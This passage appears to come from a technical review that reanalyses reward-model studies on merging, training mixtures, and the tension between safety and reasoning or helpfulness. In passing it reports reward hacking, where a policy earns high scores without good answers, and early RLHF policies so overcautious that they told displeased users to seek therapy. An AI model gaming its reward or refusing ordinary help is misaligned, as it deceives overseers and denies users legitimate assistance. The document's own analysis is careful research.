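*DogeRM* states in its main text that performance outside reasoning "did not significantly degrade", but its appendix describes a drop in safety for every merge. Both can be true if the drop is small enough to be noise. Lin and colleagues report no significance test, but the number of pairs makes a rough one possible.

A score of 44.6% on 740 pairs has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a second set of 740 similar pairs could easily give 43% or 46%. This standard error overstates the uncertainty about the drop, because both models ranked the same pairs. The uncertainty about the drop depends on how many rankings the merge changed in each direction. With MetaMath the safety score fell by 1.1 points, a net loss of about eight pairs. If the merge made nine rankings worse and one better, chance would rarely produce such a split, but 41 worse and 33 better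 would be unremarkable. By the usual 5% standard, a net loss of eight is significant only if the merge changed no more than 12 rankings.

The merge probably changed more rankings than that. It altered at least 51 of the 447 mathematics rankings and 14 of the 456 in hard chat. The losses with MAmmoTH and the code model, about six and five pairs, are even weaker evidence. All three merges lowered the score, but they share one reward model and one set of test pairs, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. The count of lost pairs is also approximate. If Lin and colleagues used the scoring that swaps the sizes of the two XSTest sets, a fall of 1.1 points could mean anything from five to thirteen lost pairs within XSTest.

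The evidence for a loss on hard chat is stronger. A net loss of 14 pairs out of 456 is statistically significant if the merge changed no more than about 44 rankings, or one in ten. So the clearest loss in the LLaMA-2 experiments is in a category that doesn't test refusals. This fits a general weakening of learned preferences better than a conflict specific to safety.

Lin and colleagues describe four code problems that the original model got right and the merged model got wrong, but they give no such list for safety. A researcher could settle the sampling question with little work by rebuilding the merges, listing the safety pairs that changed, and sorting them into harmful and harmless requests. NTU Miulab, the laboratory behind the study, has published the LLaMA-2 reward model, and both mathematics specialists are public.

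### A reward model that already preferred compliance

The LLaMA-2 reward model was poor at judging safety even before merging. It scored 44.6%, about three standard errors below the 50% expected from random scoring, even though its training prompts included the standard LLaMA-2-Chat system prompt, which instructs the assistant not to produce harmful content.

Lin and colleagues do not break the safety score into its parts, but Lambert and colleagues' test of a related model shows one way a reward model can score low. UltraRM-13B, from the makers of UltraFeedback, preferred the helpful answer on 94.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but preferred the refusal on only 30% of the dangerous prompts and 28% of the offensive ones. The LLaMA-2 reward model probably had a similar bias towards compliance, because it learned from data in which the more helpful answer usually wins.

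Safety accuracy fell from 44.6%, whereas merely adding noise to the safety scores should have moved it up towards 50%. If the fall is real, a shift in refusal preference is the more likely explanation. The merged model may have preferred harmful answers slightly more often, or it may have preferred refusals to harmless requests slightly more often, and one overall score can't distinguish the two. In any case, the LLaMA-2 experiments could hardly show whether merging makes a competent safety judge worse, because the reward model wasn't one before merging.

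### The Mistral merge

Lin and colleagues also merged a public reward model based on Mistral-7B with MAmmoTH2-7B-Plus, again at λ = 0.35. Accuracy on RewardBench mathematics rose from 55.0 to 85.0, while code fell from 93.5 to 92.6. Best-of-16 accuracy on GSM8K rose from 44.2 to 46.6, so a large gain on RewardBench again came with a modest one in choosing answers. Safety declined, but hard chat improved, which it had not done in the LLaMA-2 merges.

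This case is more relevant to the safety question because the starting model was already good at safety judgments. Lambert and colleagues list its safety score as 86.7. It preferred refusal on 97.4% of XSTest's harmful prompts and the helpful answer on 86.4% of the harmless ones, so it could tell the two apart, and merging could have weakened that ability. The improvement in hard chat also counts against a uniform weakening of everything the reward model had learned, although its hard-chat score started at 50.7, no better than guessing.

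Lin and colleagues show the size of the Mistral drop only as a curve in the appendix and give no number for λ = 0.35 in the text or tables. At 86.7% on 740 pairs, the standard error is 1.2 points, so a one-point drop would again be hard to tell from noise, but a five-point drop would not. Differences in test conditions can change scores by as much as the LLaMA-2 drops. For the unmerged Mistral model, Lin and colleagues measured 93.5 on code, whereas the results Lambert and colleagues published average 92.1. A before-and-after comparison is trustworthy only if both measurements use the same prompt format and numerical precision.

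### What larger merging weights do

The appendix shows the safety score across the whole range of λ, and Lin and colleagues describe a decline for all four merges. Reasoning accuracy on code and mathematics also falls when λ, the specialist's share, is too large. They recommend a value between 0.2 and 0.5.

Some decline is unavoidable at high λ. At λ = 1 the body of the model comes entirely from the specialist, which was never trained to score answers, and the scalar head receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. This should weaken every ability of the reward model, whatever the specialist's subject, so a low safety score at λ = 0.8 is poor evidence that mathematics in particular interferes with safety. The useful evidence comes from the range of λ where mathematics still improves, and the only published safety figures in that range are drops of about one point at λ = 0.35.

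Lin and colleagues also measured the average margin, which is the difference in score between chosen and rejected answers. As λ grew, merging with MAmmoTH first widened the margin for mathematics and then narrowed it. Merging with the code model steadily narrowed the margin for code, even at values of λ where accuracy went up. They suggest that the original reward model was already good at code, so merging could improve it less. Dilution would also narrow the margin. Lin and colleagues don't report margins for safety pairs, where narrowing would be an early sign that safety judgments were getting worse.

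To explain the safety drop, the paper cites an earlier finding that removing safety data from a reward model's training set improved its reasoning. That finding doesn't guarantee that improving a reward model's reasoning will worsen its safety judgments.

Lin and colleagues did not train a policy with any of the merged models, so it is unknown whether the drop would matter in use. Their best-of-N tests used school mathematics and simple Python problems, which don't involve harmful requests. They merged only models of about 7 billion parameters, and only by weighted averaging. They name TIES as a method that would fit their recipe but did not try it.

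### Later merges of reward models

A year later, the same four researchers tried more elaborate merging methods in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They combined text-only reward models with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which accepts images. They kept the vision model's image encoder and the reward model's scalar head, and merged the language layers in between. The merged model scores answers to questions about pictures without any training on such answers.

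They compared a weighted average with three alternatives. Task arithmetic adds both task vectors to the base model, each multiplied by the same λ. TIES also drops the smallest entries of each task vector. DARE deletes a random share of each task vector's entries and scales up the rest. They chose the settings using 400 validation pairs from a separate image dataset rather than the test data. The table gives overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs about images, where random choice scores 50%.

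| Method | Tulu-2.5 reward model | Tulu-3 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Text reward model alone | 38.9 | 43.0 |
| Weighted average | 51.0 | 51.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9 | 63.7 |
| TIES | 56.2 | 66.0 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7 | 65.4 |
| DARE with TIES | 57.4 | 63.2 |

The weighted average, the method used in *DogeRM*, did worst with both reward models. Task arithmetic need not dilute either model, since at λ = 1 it keeps both task vectors at full strength. It also gave wider margins in three of Li and colleagues' four worked examples. In one, a question about what is left on a tray, the better answer led by 0.2 points after weighted averaging and by 1.9 after task arithmetic. Dilution thus seems to have made these merged models worse, at least at judging images.

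The overall scores again obscure losses on some tasks. The TIES merge with the Tulu-3 reward model has the highest score in the table because its accuracy on hallucination (descriptions of things that are not in the picture) rose from 36.6 to 74.1, but its accuracy on reasoning fell from 56.6 to 50.9. The same merge also did worse than random picking when choosing the best of eight answers to questions about text in images. It was right 28.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% for random picking.

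None of these results measure safety, because VL-RewardBench covers only general instructions, hallucination and reasoning. Li and colleagues also did not train a policy, citing limited computing power and the sensitivity of reinforcement learning to its settings. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), published in the same month, provides a suitable test, with 5,211 preference pairs about images in six domains, including safety. Most of the models tested on it did poorly on safety and reasoning, so a merged reward model would start from a weak baseline in those domains.

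Other work merges models that have all learned to score. *Merge and Guide* (2025) averages value models, which estimate the reward an unfinished answer will earn and can therefore guide a policy as it writes. Guidance from the merged model came close to guidance from a weighted combination of the separate models' predictions. *UMM-RM* (2025) splits layers of a reward model into several parallel "experts", trains them, and averages them back into an ordinary reward model. This is meant to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy finds answers that score well without being good. These results suggest that averaging weights need not harm a scoring model. They are less informative about *DogeRM*, where the specialist had only learned to write solutions and had not been trained to work with the reward model's head.

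### Adding the same skills by training

A drop like the one in *DogeRM* can occur without merging. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and used reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. The table shows the model's accuracy on parts of RewardBench as they added one domain after another.

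| Training so far | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Mathematics | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

Safety accuracy fell by 3.0 points with mathematics and by another 0.9 with code, a net loss of about 29 pairs. This is better evidence for a loss of safety accuracy than *DogeRM* provides, because the loss is several times that in the LLaMA-2 merges and the model started well above chance. It still comes from a single sequence of training runs, and a model that writes out its reasoning can reach different verdicts on the same pair from one attempt to the next, which adds noise. The result also may not carry over to the reward models that Lin and colleagues merged, because this model writes text and has no scalar head.

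Su and colleagues attribute such trade-offs to gradients that point in opposing directions, but a shortage of safety data explains the results at least as well. The safety score fell while the training data contained no safety pairs, then rose to 82.2, ten points above where it began, once they added some. In that last step, the maths score fell by only 1.3 points and the code score rose slightly. Dilution through weight averaging cannot have caused the decline in safety, since Su and colleagues averaged no weights in these runs.

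## Removing safety data from a reward model's training mixture

To explain why merging lowered safety scores, Lin and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with Eurus-RM-7B, a reward model built for reasoning. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained the model with and without its safety data. Removing that data made the model much worse at judging safety. Whether it became better or worse at judging reasoning depends on the benchmark and, for one benchmark, on the version of the paper.

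### The Eurus training mixture

| Dataset | Content | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraInteract | Mathematics, code and logic | 460,000 | 57% |
| UltraFeedback | General chat and instructions | 340,000 | 42% |
| UltraSafety | Safety | 3,000 | 0.4% |

Yuan and colleagues built UltraInteract themselves. They took problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not solve, mostly from datasets with known answers, and had language models attempt them step by step, often by running Python code. After an incorrect attempt, the model received the Python output and a critique from GPT-4 and tried again, for up to five rounds. Each preference pair consists of a correct attempt and an incorrect one. This process produced 220,000 pairs, and matching correct attempts with incorrect ones from other rounds added another 240,000.

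The reward model had also been trained on much of this material before its preference training began. It started from a version of Mistral-7B that Yuan and colleagues had fine-tuned on 287,000 correct UltraInteract answers and 112,000 general examples.

For the UltraInteract pairs, they add two terms to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − log σ(r(chosen)) − log σ(−r(rejected)).

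The new terms push the scores of correct answers above zero and those of wrong answers below it. If the chosen answer scores 5 and the rejected one 3, the Bradley–Terry part of the loss is 0.13, the same as for scores of 1 and −1. But the new terms add 3.06 to the loss for scores of 5 and 3, and 0.63 for scores of 1 and −1. Yuan and colleagues argue that the level of the scores matters in reasoning because correct answers are much rarer than wrong ones. The general and safety pairs keep the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

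### Scores without the safety pairs

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | 96.5 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 82.4 |
| Without UltraSafety | 96.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 81.7 | 78.0 |
| UltraInteract only | 95.1 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 73.4 | 73.3 |

These are RewardBench scores. Yuan and colleagues print the averages of the last two rows the other way round, apparently by mistake, since the averages shown here match the four scores in each row. Dropping UltraFeedback as well lowers the average by almost five points, but the printed averages show a gain of that size.

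Removing UltraSafety lowered the safety score by 13 points, or roughly 96 of the 740 test pairs, although the dataset supplied fewer than one in 250 training pairs. The drop is far too large to be sampling error. Yuan and colleagues report only a single safety score, so it is less clear what ability the model lost. Under the weights that fit RewardBench's published averages, a model that always prefers refusal would get 79%, nearly as much as the full Eurus model. UltraSafety may therefore have mainly taught the model to prefer refusals, and done little to teach it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

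The reasoning score also fell, by 5.3 points. The standard error of this drop is about 1.5 points even if we treat the two models as tested on separate sets of pairs, so the choice of test pairs does not explain it. Variation between training runs might explain it, since the table gives only one result for each mixture. It would be surprising if 3,000 safety pairs contributed five points of reasoning accuracy.

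The model trained only on reasoning pairs has the lowest reasoning score of the three, 13.6 points below the full model, so adding other data to the reasoning data did not hurt reasoning on this benchmark. One possible reason for the gap is that RewardBench's short solutions look quite unlike UltraInteract's multi-round attempts, so general preference data helps the model apply what it has learned.

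### The claim that safety data hurts reasoning

Lin and colleagues nevertheless read the experiment as "suggesting that modeling safety may hurt reasoning". The only support for this in the published tables comes from mathematics questions in the Auto-J test set. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) built that set in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, with 24 pairs of answers for each of 58 kinds of task. Human annotators marked one answer in each pair as better or called a tie.

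The first version of the Eurus paper (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) has the same RewardBench scores as the 2025 version but different Auto-J scores. The pair counts in this table were calculated from the percentages.

| Auto-J subset | All three datasets | Without UltraSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 2024 version | 62.5 (45 of 72) | 61.1 (44 of 72) |
| Mathematics, 2025 version | 82.5 (33 of 40) | 90.0 (36 of 40) |
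| Code, 2024 version | 67.5 (81 of 120) | 66.7 (80 of 120) |
| Code, 2025 version | 87.5 (70 of 80) | 87.5 (70 of 80) |

In the 2024 version, the mathematics column seems to cover all of Auto-J's exam questions, because GPT-4 scores 51.4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 40.3, the same scores Li and colleagues report for the exam group. In the 2025 version, the column's percentages are consistent with 40 pairs, and no other number of pairs up to 72 matches all five rows.

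The most likely reason for the smaller number is that Yuan and colleagues dropped the ties, which make up 373 of Auto-J's 1,392 labels. A reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, so its scores can indicate a tie only if someone sets a threshold for how close they must be. GAIR-NLP searched for the best threshold for each reward model on the leaderboard in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023), its code and data release for Auto-J. Dropping ties removes the need for a threshold and raises the benchmark scores. But the 2025 table still has the old figures for GPT-4 and the other baselines, so it appears to compare them with Eurus on different sets of pairs.

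The rise in the Auto-J score from 82.5 to 90.0 is only three more correct pairs out of 40. Even in the most favourable case, where removing UltraSafety corrected three rankings and spoiled none, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in four. RewardBench's reasoning section has 1,431 pairs, and its score fell. I therefore give the Auto-J rise almost no weight.

Lin and colleagues cite a third version, which Yuan and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2024. Its abstract closely matches that of the first version. If its tables do too, all three reasoning measures (RewardBench reasoning, Auto-J mathematics and Auto-J code) fall when UltraSafety is removed, and the claim has no support. But Lin and colleagues dropped ties from their own Auto-J tests and say they followed Yuan and colleagues in preparing the data. This may mean that the workshop version already had the later figures,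 in which case the claim rests on three pairs.

The evidence that safety training weakens reasoning is stronger for language models that write answers than for reward models. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training lowered one model's average reasoning accuracy by 7% with one safety dataset and by 31% with another. *Beyond SFT* (2025), however, found that reinforcement learning for safety left reasoning close to its original level. Neither result transfers directly to reward models, because a reward model only has to recognise the better solution, while a model that writes answers has to solve the problem itself.

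### The missing comparison

Yuan and colleagues conclude the opposite of Lin and colleagues. They call UltraInteract "compatible" with the other two datasets and write that improving reasoning with it "does not sacrifice others", meaning the reward model's other abilities. Their experiment cannot establish this either, because they never removed only the reasoning data. The table below gives RewardBench safety scores for models that were all trained on UltraFeedback.

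| | With UltraSafety | Without UltraSafety |
|---|---|---|
| With UltraInteract | 80.7 | 67.7 |
| Without UltraInteract | No result | No result |

The bottom row, a model trained with UltraSafety but without UltraInteract, would show whether reasoning data erodes safety judgments. If that model scored 88, adding the reasoning data would have lowered the safety score by about seven points. If it scored 75, adding the data would have raised it. A fair test would also have to keep the number of training steps the same, since UltraInteract supplies more than half of the pairs, and start from a model that had not already been fine-tuned on UltraInteract answers.

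Other reward models are poor substitutes for the missing results. Starling-RM-7B, which is the same size as Eurus-RM-7B, scores 88.6 on safety and 74.6 on reasoning, but the larger Starling-RM-34B scores about 90 on both, so the two models don't show a consistent trade-off. The LLaMA-2 reward model that Lin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone scored 44.6 on safety, 23 points below the Eurus model trained on UltraFeedback and UltraInteract. The two models also differ in their base model and earlier fine-tuning, so this gap doesn't establish that reasoning data improves safety judgments.

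Whether safety data harms reasoning is some evidence of whether reasoning data harms safety, because to first order the effect of a training step of either kind on the other's loss depends on the same inner product of gradients, g_s · g_r. If the fall in RewardBench reasoning without UltraSafety is real, it is weak evidence that this product is positive and that the two kinds of data help each other. But the symmetry holds only for steps of equal size from the same weights, and the Eurus mixture has about 150 reasoning pairs for every safety pair. Even if the two conflict too weakly for 3,000 safety pairs to noticeably harm reasoning, 460,000 reasoning pairs could still harm safety considerably.

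Yuan and colleagues' tests of the loss function are more directly relevant, because they kept all the data and changed only the loss. The changes presumably affected only the UltraInteract pairs, since the other pairs use only the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Loss on reasoning pairs | RewardBench safety | RewardBench reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry only | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| New terms only | 83.8 | 84.2 |
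| Both | 80.7 | 87.0 |

Adding the new terms to the Bradley–Terry loss raised reasoning by 9.5 points and safety by 1.2, so at least in this pair of runs, a large gain in reasoning did not reduce safety. Adding the Bradley–Terry loss to the new terms raised reasoning by 2.8 points and lowered safety by 3.1. Interference would produce this pattern, but the drop in safety is only about 23 pairs, or 1.6 standard errors by the same rough method as above.

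### The Skywork mixture

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran into a trade-off while choosing safety data for a much smaller mixture. Malik and colleagues later used this Skywork mixture in their RewardBench 2 experiments.

| Source | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie, mathematics | 29,657 | 36% |
| Magpie, code | 8,193 | 10% |
| Magpie, other tasks | 21,689 | 26% |
| OffsetBias (fluent answers with planted errors) | 8,504 | 10% |
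| HelpSteer2 (answers rated by people) | 7,221 | 9% |
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 6,709 | 8% |

Language models wrote all the Magpie prompts and answers, and another reward model ranked the answers. For the safety pairs, Liu and colleagues marked the refusal as chosen when the prompt was harmful and the compliant answer as chosen when the prompt was harmless. The pairs therefore teach a reward model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones as well as to favor refusals.

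An early version of Liu and colleagues' reward model, trained without WildGuardMix, already ranked that dataset's ordinary safety pairs well, so they tried adding its adversarial pairs, which are written to be hard to classify. Adding all of these hurt the model's general preference judgments more than it helped safety on an internal validation set. When they kept only the adversarial pairs that the early model had already ranked correctly, safety still improved and general performance hardly changed. They give no numbers for either outcome.

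Pairs that a model ranks wrongly produce the largest gradients, so they probably caused most of the damage. Some of them may also have been mislabelled. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly change the weights less, but they can widen narrow safety margins and keep other training from eroding them. The trade-off may therefore have come from a difficult or mislabelled part of the safety data. It concerned general preferences, and there was no separate result for reasoning.

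Liu and colleagues report safety and reasoning separately for the finished mixtures, using reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B. Preference 700K is an older public mixture that includes UltraInteract and UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Safety, 8B | Reasoning, 8B | Safety, 27B | Reasoning, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 89.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| Skywork before filtering (378K) | 91.5 | 96.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 |
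| Skywork after filtering (80K) | 90.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Skywork without overlapping prompts (77K) | 92.7 | 96.7 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

On RewardBench, the two scores mostly rise and fall together, and no mixture gains much on one at the expense of the other. Mathematics and code make up 46% of the filtered data, yet both models score above 90 on safety. A reward model can evidently train on a large share of reasoning data and still do well on this safety test if the mixture also contains several thousand safety pairs. As with Eurus, there is no version without the reasoning data for comparison, so the safety scores might have been higher without it.

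In the last row, Liu and colleagues removed Magpie pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench's and kept the WildGuardMix pairs. Safety rose by 2.1 points in the smaller model and 1.0 in the larger one. They suspect that the removed pairs expressed preferences at odds with the benchmark's, though they also began using a validation set to decide when to stop training. So a change of a point or two in safety, about the size of the drops after merging in the LLaMA-2 experiments, doesn't necessarily come from a conflict between safety and reasoning.

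The choice of loss function had a similar effect. Liu and colleagues tried cross-entropy, among other losses, which has the same formula as the two terms that Yuan and colleagues added for reasoning pairs. Replacing Bradley–Terry with cross-entropy on all the data raised the 27B model's safety score from 92.0 to 94.0, but lowered reasoning from 96.1 to 94.5 and chat from 95.8 to 74.9. In Eurus, the same replacement on the reasoning pairs raised both safety and reasoning. The relation between safety and reasoning therefore depends on more than the data mixture.

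### Later changes to the mixture

When Malik and colleagues added the Tulu mixture to the Skywork data, WildGuardMix's share of the training pairs fell from 8% to about 2%. This helps explain why safety fell in most of their smaller models.

Su and colleagues came closer to the comparison missing from the Eurus paper. They trained a critique-writing reward model, and its safety score fell as they added mathematics and code. But they added safety pairs only at the end, so they did not test whether reasoning data lowers safety when the mixture includes safety pairs from the start. Testing this for a reward model with a scalar head would require training each of the two missing Eurus models several times and scoring them separately on harmful and harmless requests.

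## Reward models trained on helpfulness, harmlessness or both

Experiments have compared reward models trained on helpfulness data alone, harmlessness data alone, and both together. The Eurus experiment lacked an equivalent comparison for its own kinds of data. Helpfulness differs from skill at mathematics, but these experiments used reward models with a scalar head and reported results for harmful and harmless requests separately.

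### The first measurements

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the preference pairs now known as HH-RLHF. For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked a language model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of two, which became the rejected answer.

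Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They varied the share of harmlessness pairs from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and kept the total at 42,000 pairs. Models trained only on helpfulness pairs or only on harmlessness pairs scored far below 50% on the other kind. Random guessing would give about 50%, so these models had learned a preference that was consistently wrong for the other task. For example, when someone asks for help with a robbery, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one.

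Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both, and the exact mixture mattered less for larger models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that a reward model may first classify the request and then score the answer accordingly, and that larger models are better at classifying. They also warn that conclusions drawn only from small models could be wrong for large ones.

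Bai and colleagues ran one test that comes close to adding a skill. They trained reward models on pairs of summaries, on the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and on the two datasets combined. The large models trained on the combined data lost no accuracy on either dataset, and Bai and colleagues call the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness "relatively unique". However, summarisation is only one skill, and it is easy to keep separate from refusals.

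Bai and colleagues also found that many of their early policies were so cautious that they told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. They think reinforcement learning had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, since a policy can earn a high harmlessness score just by declining to answer. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this.

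### Fifty-four small reward models

In 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova repeated the comparison with public models and benchmarks in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They started from three sizes of SmolLM2 (135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters) and three of GPT-2 (small, medium and large). From each of these six language models, they trained a helpful-only, a harmless-only and a mixed reward model with three random seeds each, for a total of 54. They updated all the weights and used the Bradley–Terry loss. The mixed models used all of HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000 pairs, roughly 73% of them about helpfulness.

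They tested the models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and sorted the tasks into 17 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness. The table gives mean accuracy on the harmlessness tasks across all model sizes and seeds. The two rows of means are calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
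| XSTest, should respond | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
| *Mean of the two* | 52.2 | 51.4 | 75.0 |
| RM-Bench, should refuse | 97.4 | 8.3 | 84.0 |
| RM-Bench, should respond | 11.6 | 91.7 | 57.8 |
| *Mean of the two* | 54.5 | 50.0 | 70.9 |
| Refusals, dangerous | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 |
| Refusals, offensive | 99.0 | 18.7 | 87.0 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 88.7 | 11.2 | 31.2 |
| RewardBench 2 safety (chance 25%) | 69.7 | 11.1 | 33.4 |

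The harmless-only models prefer refusals to almost everything, including answers to innocent questions. The helpful-only models prefer compliance almost as consistently, and ranked a refusal above dangerous content in only 4 of 1,800 cases. Neither kind has much harm discrimination, since their average scores across the two halves are close to the 50% that a completely one-sided model would get. The training data explain this well, because the harmlessness pairs come from attempts to provoke the model, and a model trained on them alone sees few innocent requests where the helpful answer should win.

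Only the mixed models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to a useful degree, but Tanwar and Atanasova base their case for interference on how far these models fall short of models trained on only one objective. On the eight harmlessness tasks, the harmless-only models average 70.8% and the mixed models 60.6%. But six of those tasks always reward the refusal or the safer answer, so a model that always preferred refusals would average 75%. Much of the ten-point gap therefore reflects the harmless-only models' bias toward refusals and safer answers.

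The mixed models ranked dangerous content above a refusal in 58% of the RewardBench pairs designed to test for this error, and they also did badly on Do-Not-Answer and RewardBench 2 safety. A plausible cause is that harmlessness pairs make up only about a quarter of their training data. A developer would probably not accept such a reward model, however well it did on XSTest.

The reward models' accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs is better evidence of interference. Each specialist model was tested on the kind of pairs it was trained on, and the mixed models were tested on both kinds.

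| Starting model | Helpful-only, held-out | Harmless-only, held-out | Mixed, held-out | Mixed, XSTest mean | Mixed, dangerous refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 67.9 | 15.3 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 35.7 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 83.1 | 69.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 71.5 | 37.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 75.0 | 47.3 |
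| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 44.3 |

Every mixed model did worse on held-out pairs than both of its specialists. In SmolLM2, the gap to the weaker specialist shrank from 5.9 points in the smallest model to 0.6 in the largest, as the results of Bai and colleagues would suggest. GPT-2 showed no such trend, but the three mixed runs of GPT-2 large varied widely. If the SmolLM2 trend continued, a reward model of the size that developers now use would lose very little from learning both objectives, but three sizes are too few to establish that.

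### Mathematics need not suffer

Adding harmlessness pairs to the helpfulness pairs did not make these reward models worse at judging mathematics.

| Test | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench mathematics (Math-PRM) | 47.5 | 71.6 | 78.9 |
| RewardBench 2 mathematics (chance 25%) | 35.1 | 39.8 | 40.1 |

On Math-PRM, the mixed models even beat the helpful-only models by 7.4 points, but the scores of individual models make it doubtful that this gap has much to do with mathematics. The smallest mixed SmolLM2 model scored 94.3 and the largest 54.4. Among the harmless-only models, all three GPT-2 sizes scored between 64 and 76, while two of the three SmolLM2 sizes scored below 20. Random choice on two-way comparisons would score about 50%, so a model that scores 19% must consistently prefer some feature that is more common in the wrong answers.

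Style is the obvious candidate explanation, as it was for the gains from merging in MetaMath. *AceMath* (2024) notes that human-written solutions, like the correct ones in Math-PRM, tend to be shorter and less detailed than generated ones, which may partly explain why some reward models score above 95% on this set. It contrasts this with RewardMath, where the reward model must pick out a correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4, from nine wrong ones, and most reward models score about 30% or less. A small reward model that favors short answers could therefore do very well on Math-PRM without checking the algebra.

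The RewardBench 2 result is more trustworthy, and it shows no change between the helpful-only and mixed versions of the largest SmolLM2 model, which both scored 46.1. Across all 17 helpfulness tasks, the mixed models scored 0.9 points lower on average than the helpful-only models. Adding harmlessness data therefore reduced these models' abilities only slightly, though they could do little mathematics to begin with. None of them trained on a dedicated set of mathematics pairs, so the experiment does not test whether learning mathematics damages safety judgments.

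The harmless-only models also did surprisingly well on the four adversarial sets of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks more attractive. They scored 64% to 74%, against 21% to 41% for the helpful-only models. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers. It may instead teach the model to prefer plainer or less forthcoming answers, which happen to be the right ones on trick questions. The harmless-only models scored only 16% on the hard part of AlpacaEval, an ordinary test of instruction following, so they were usually wrong when the more attractive answer really was better.

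### What behavioural retention measures

To quantify interference, Tanwar and Atanasova introduce a measure called behavioural retention. They take all the test items that at least one specialist gets right, and compute the share of them that the mixed model also gets right:

retention = |C(mixed) ∩ (C(helpful) ∪ C(harmless))| / |C(helpful) ∪ C(harmless)|,

where C is the set of items a model gets right. Retention averages 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks. It ranges from 0.96 on the hard part of AlpacaEval to 0.24 on one of the LLMBar sets. They read this as a sign that joint training keeps simple behaviours and degrades more specialised ones.

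Low retention does not necessarily mean that the mixed model lost a skill. Suppose one specialist always prefers refusal and the other always prefers compliance. On XSTest, the first gets every harmful prompt right and the second gets every harmless prompt right, so at least one specialist is right on every prompt. Retention then equals the mixed model's accuracy. If the mixed model is right on 80% of each group, its retention is 0.80, an apparent loss of 20%, even though it can tell the two groups apart and neither specialist could.

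The actual specialists are close to this extreme. The mixed models have an accuracy of 86.1% and a retention of 0.86 on XSTest's harmful prompts, 41.6% and 0.43 on dangerous refusals, and 87.0% and 0.87 on offensive refusals. Accuracy and retention differ by less than four points on seven of the eight harmlessness tasks, so retention adds almost no information beyond accuracy on those seven.

Lucky guesses also distort the retention measure. If two models guess at random on two-way comparisons, at least one of them is right on 75% of the items, and a third model that guesses at random retains half of those. On RewardBench 2 mathematics, for example, the mixed models' retention was 0.54, even though they were as accurate as the helpful-only models. Measuring the retention of a specialist retrained with a different random seed would provide a useful baseline, showing how much of the shortfall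 is ordinary variation between runs.

Another sign of tension is that the mixed models' scores were closer to zero than the specialists' scores, even on pairs the mixed models ranked correctly. Bai and colleagues had likewise found their mixed reward models slightly under-confident, meaning that the models ranked pairs correctly more often than their score margins implied.

### Looking for the conflict inside the model

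Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the neurons responsible. Each layer of these models contains several thousand neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, as the model reads a text. They averaged each neuron's activation in the helpful-only model over the helpfulness data and kept the 10% of neurons with the highest averages. They did the same for the harmless-only model with the harmlessness data, and for the mixed model. Most of the selected neurons are in the last third of the layers.

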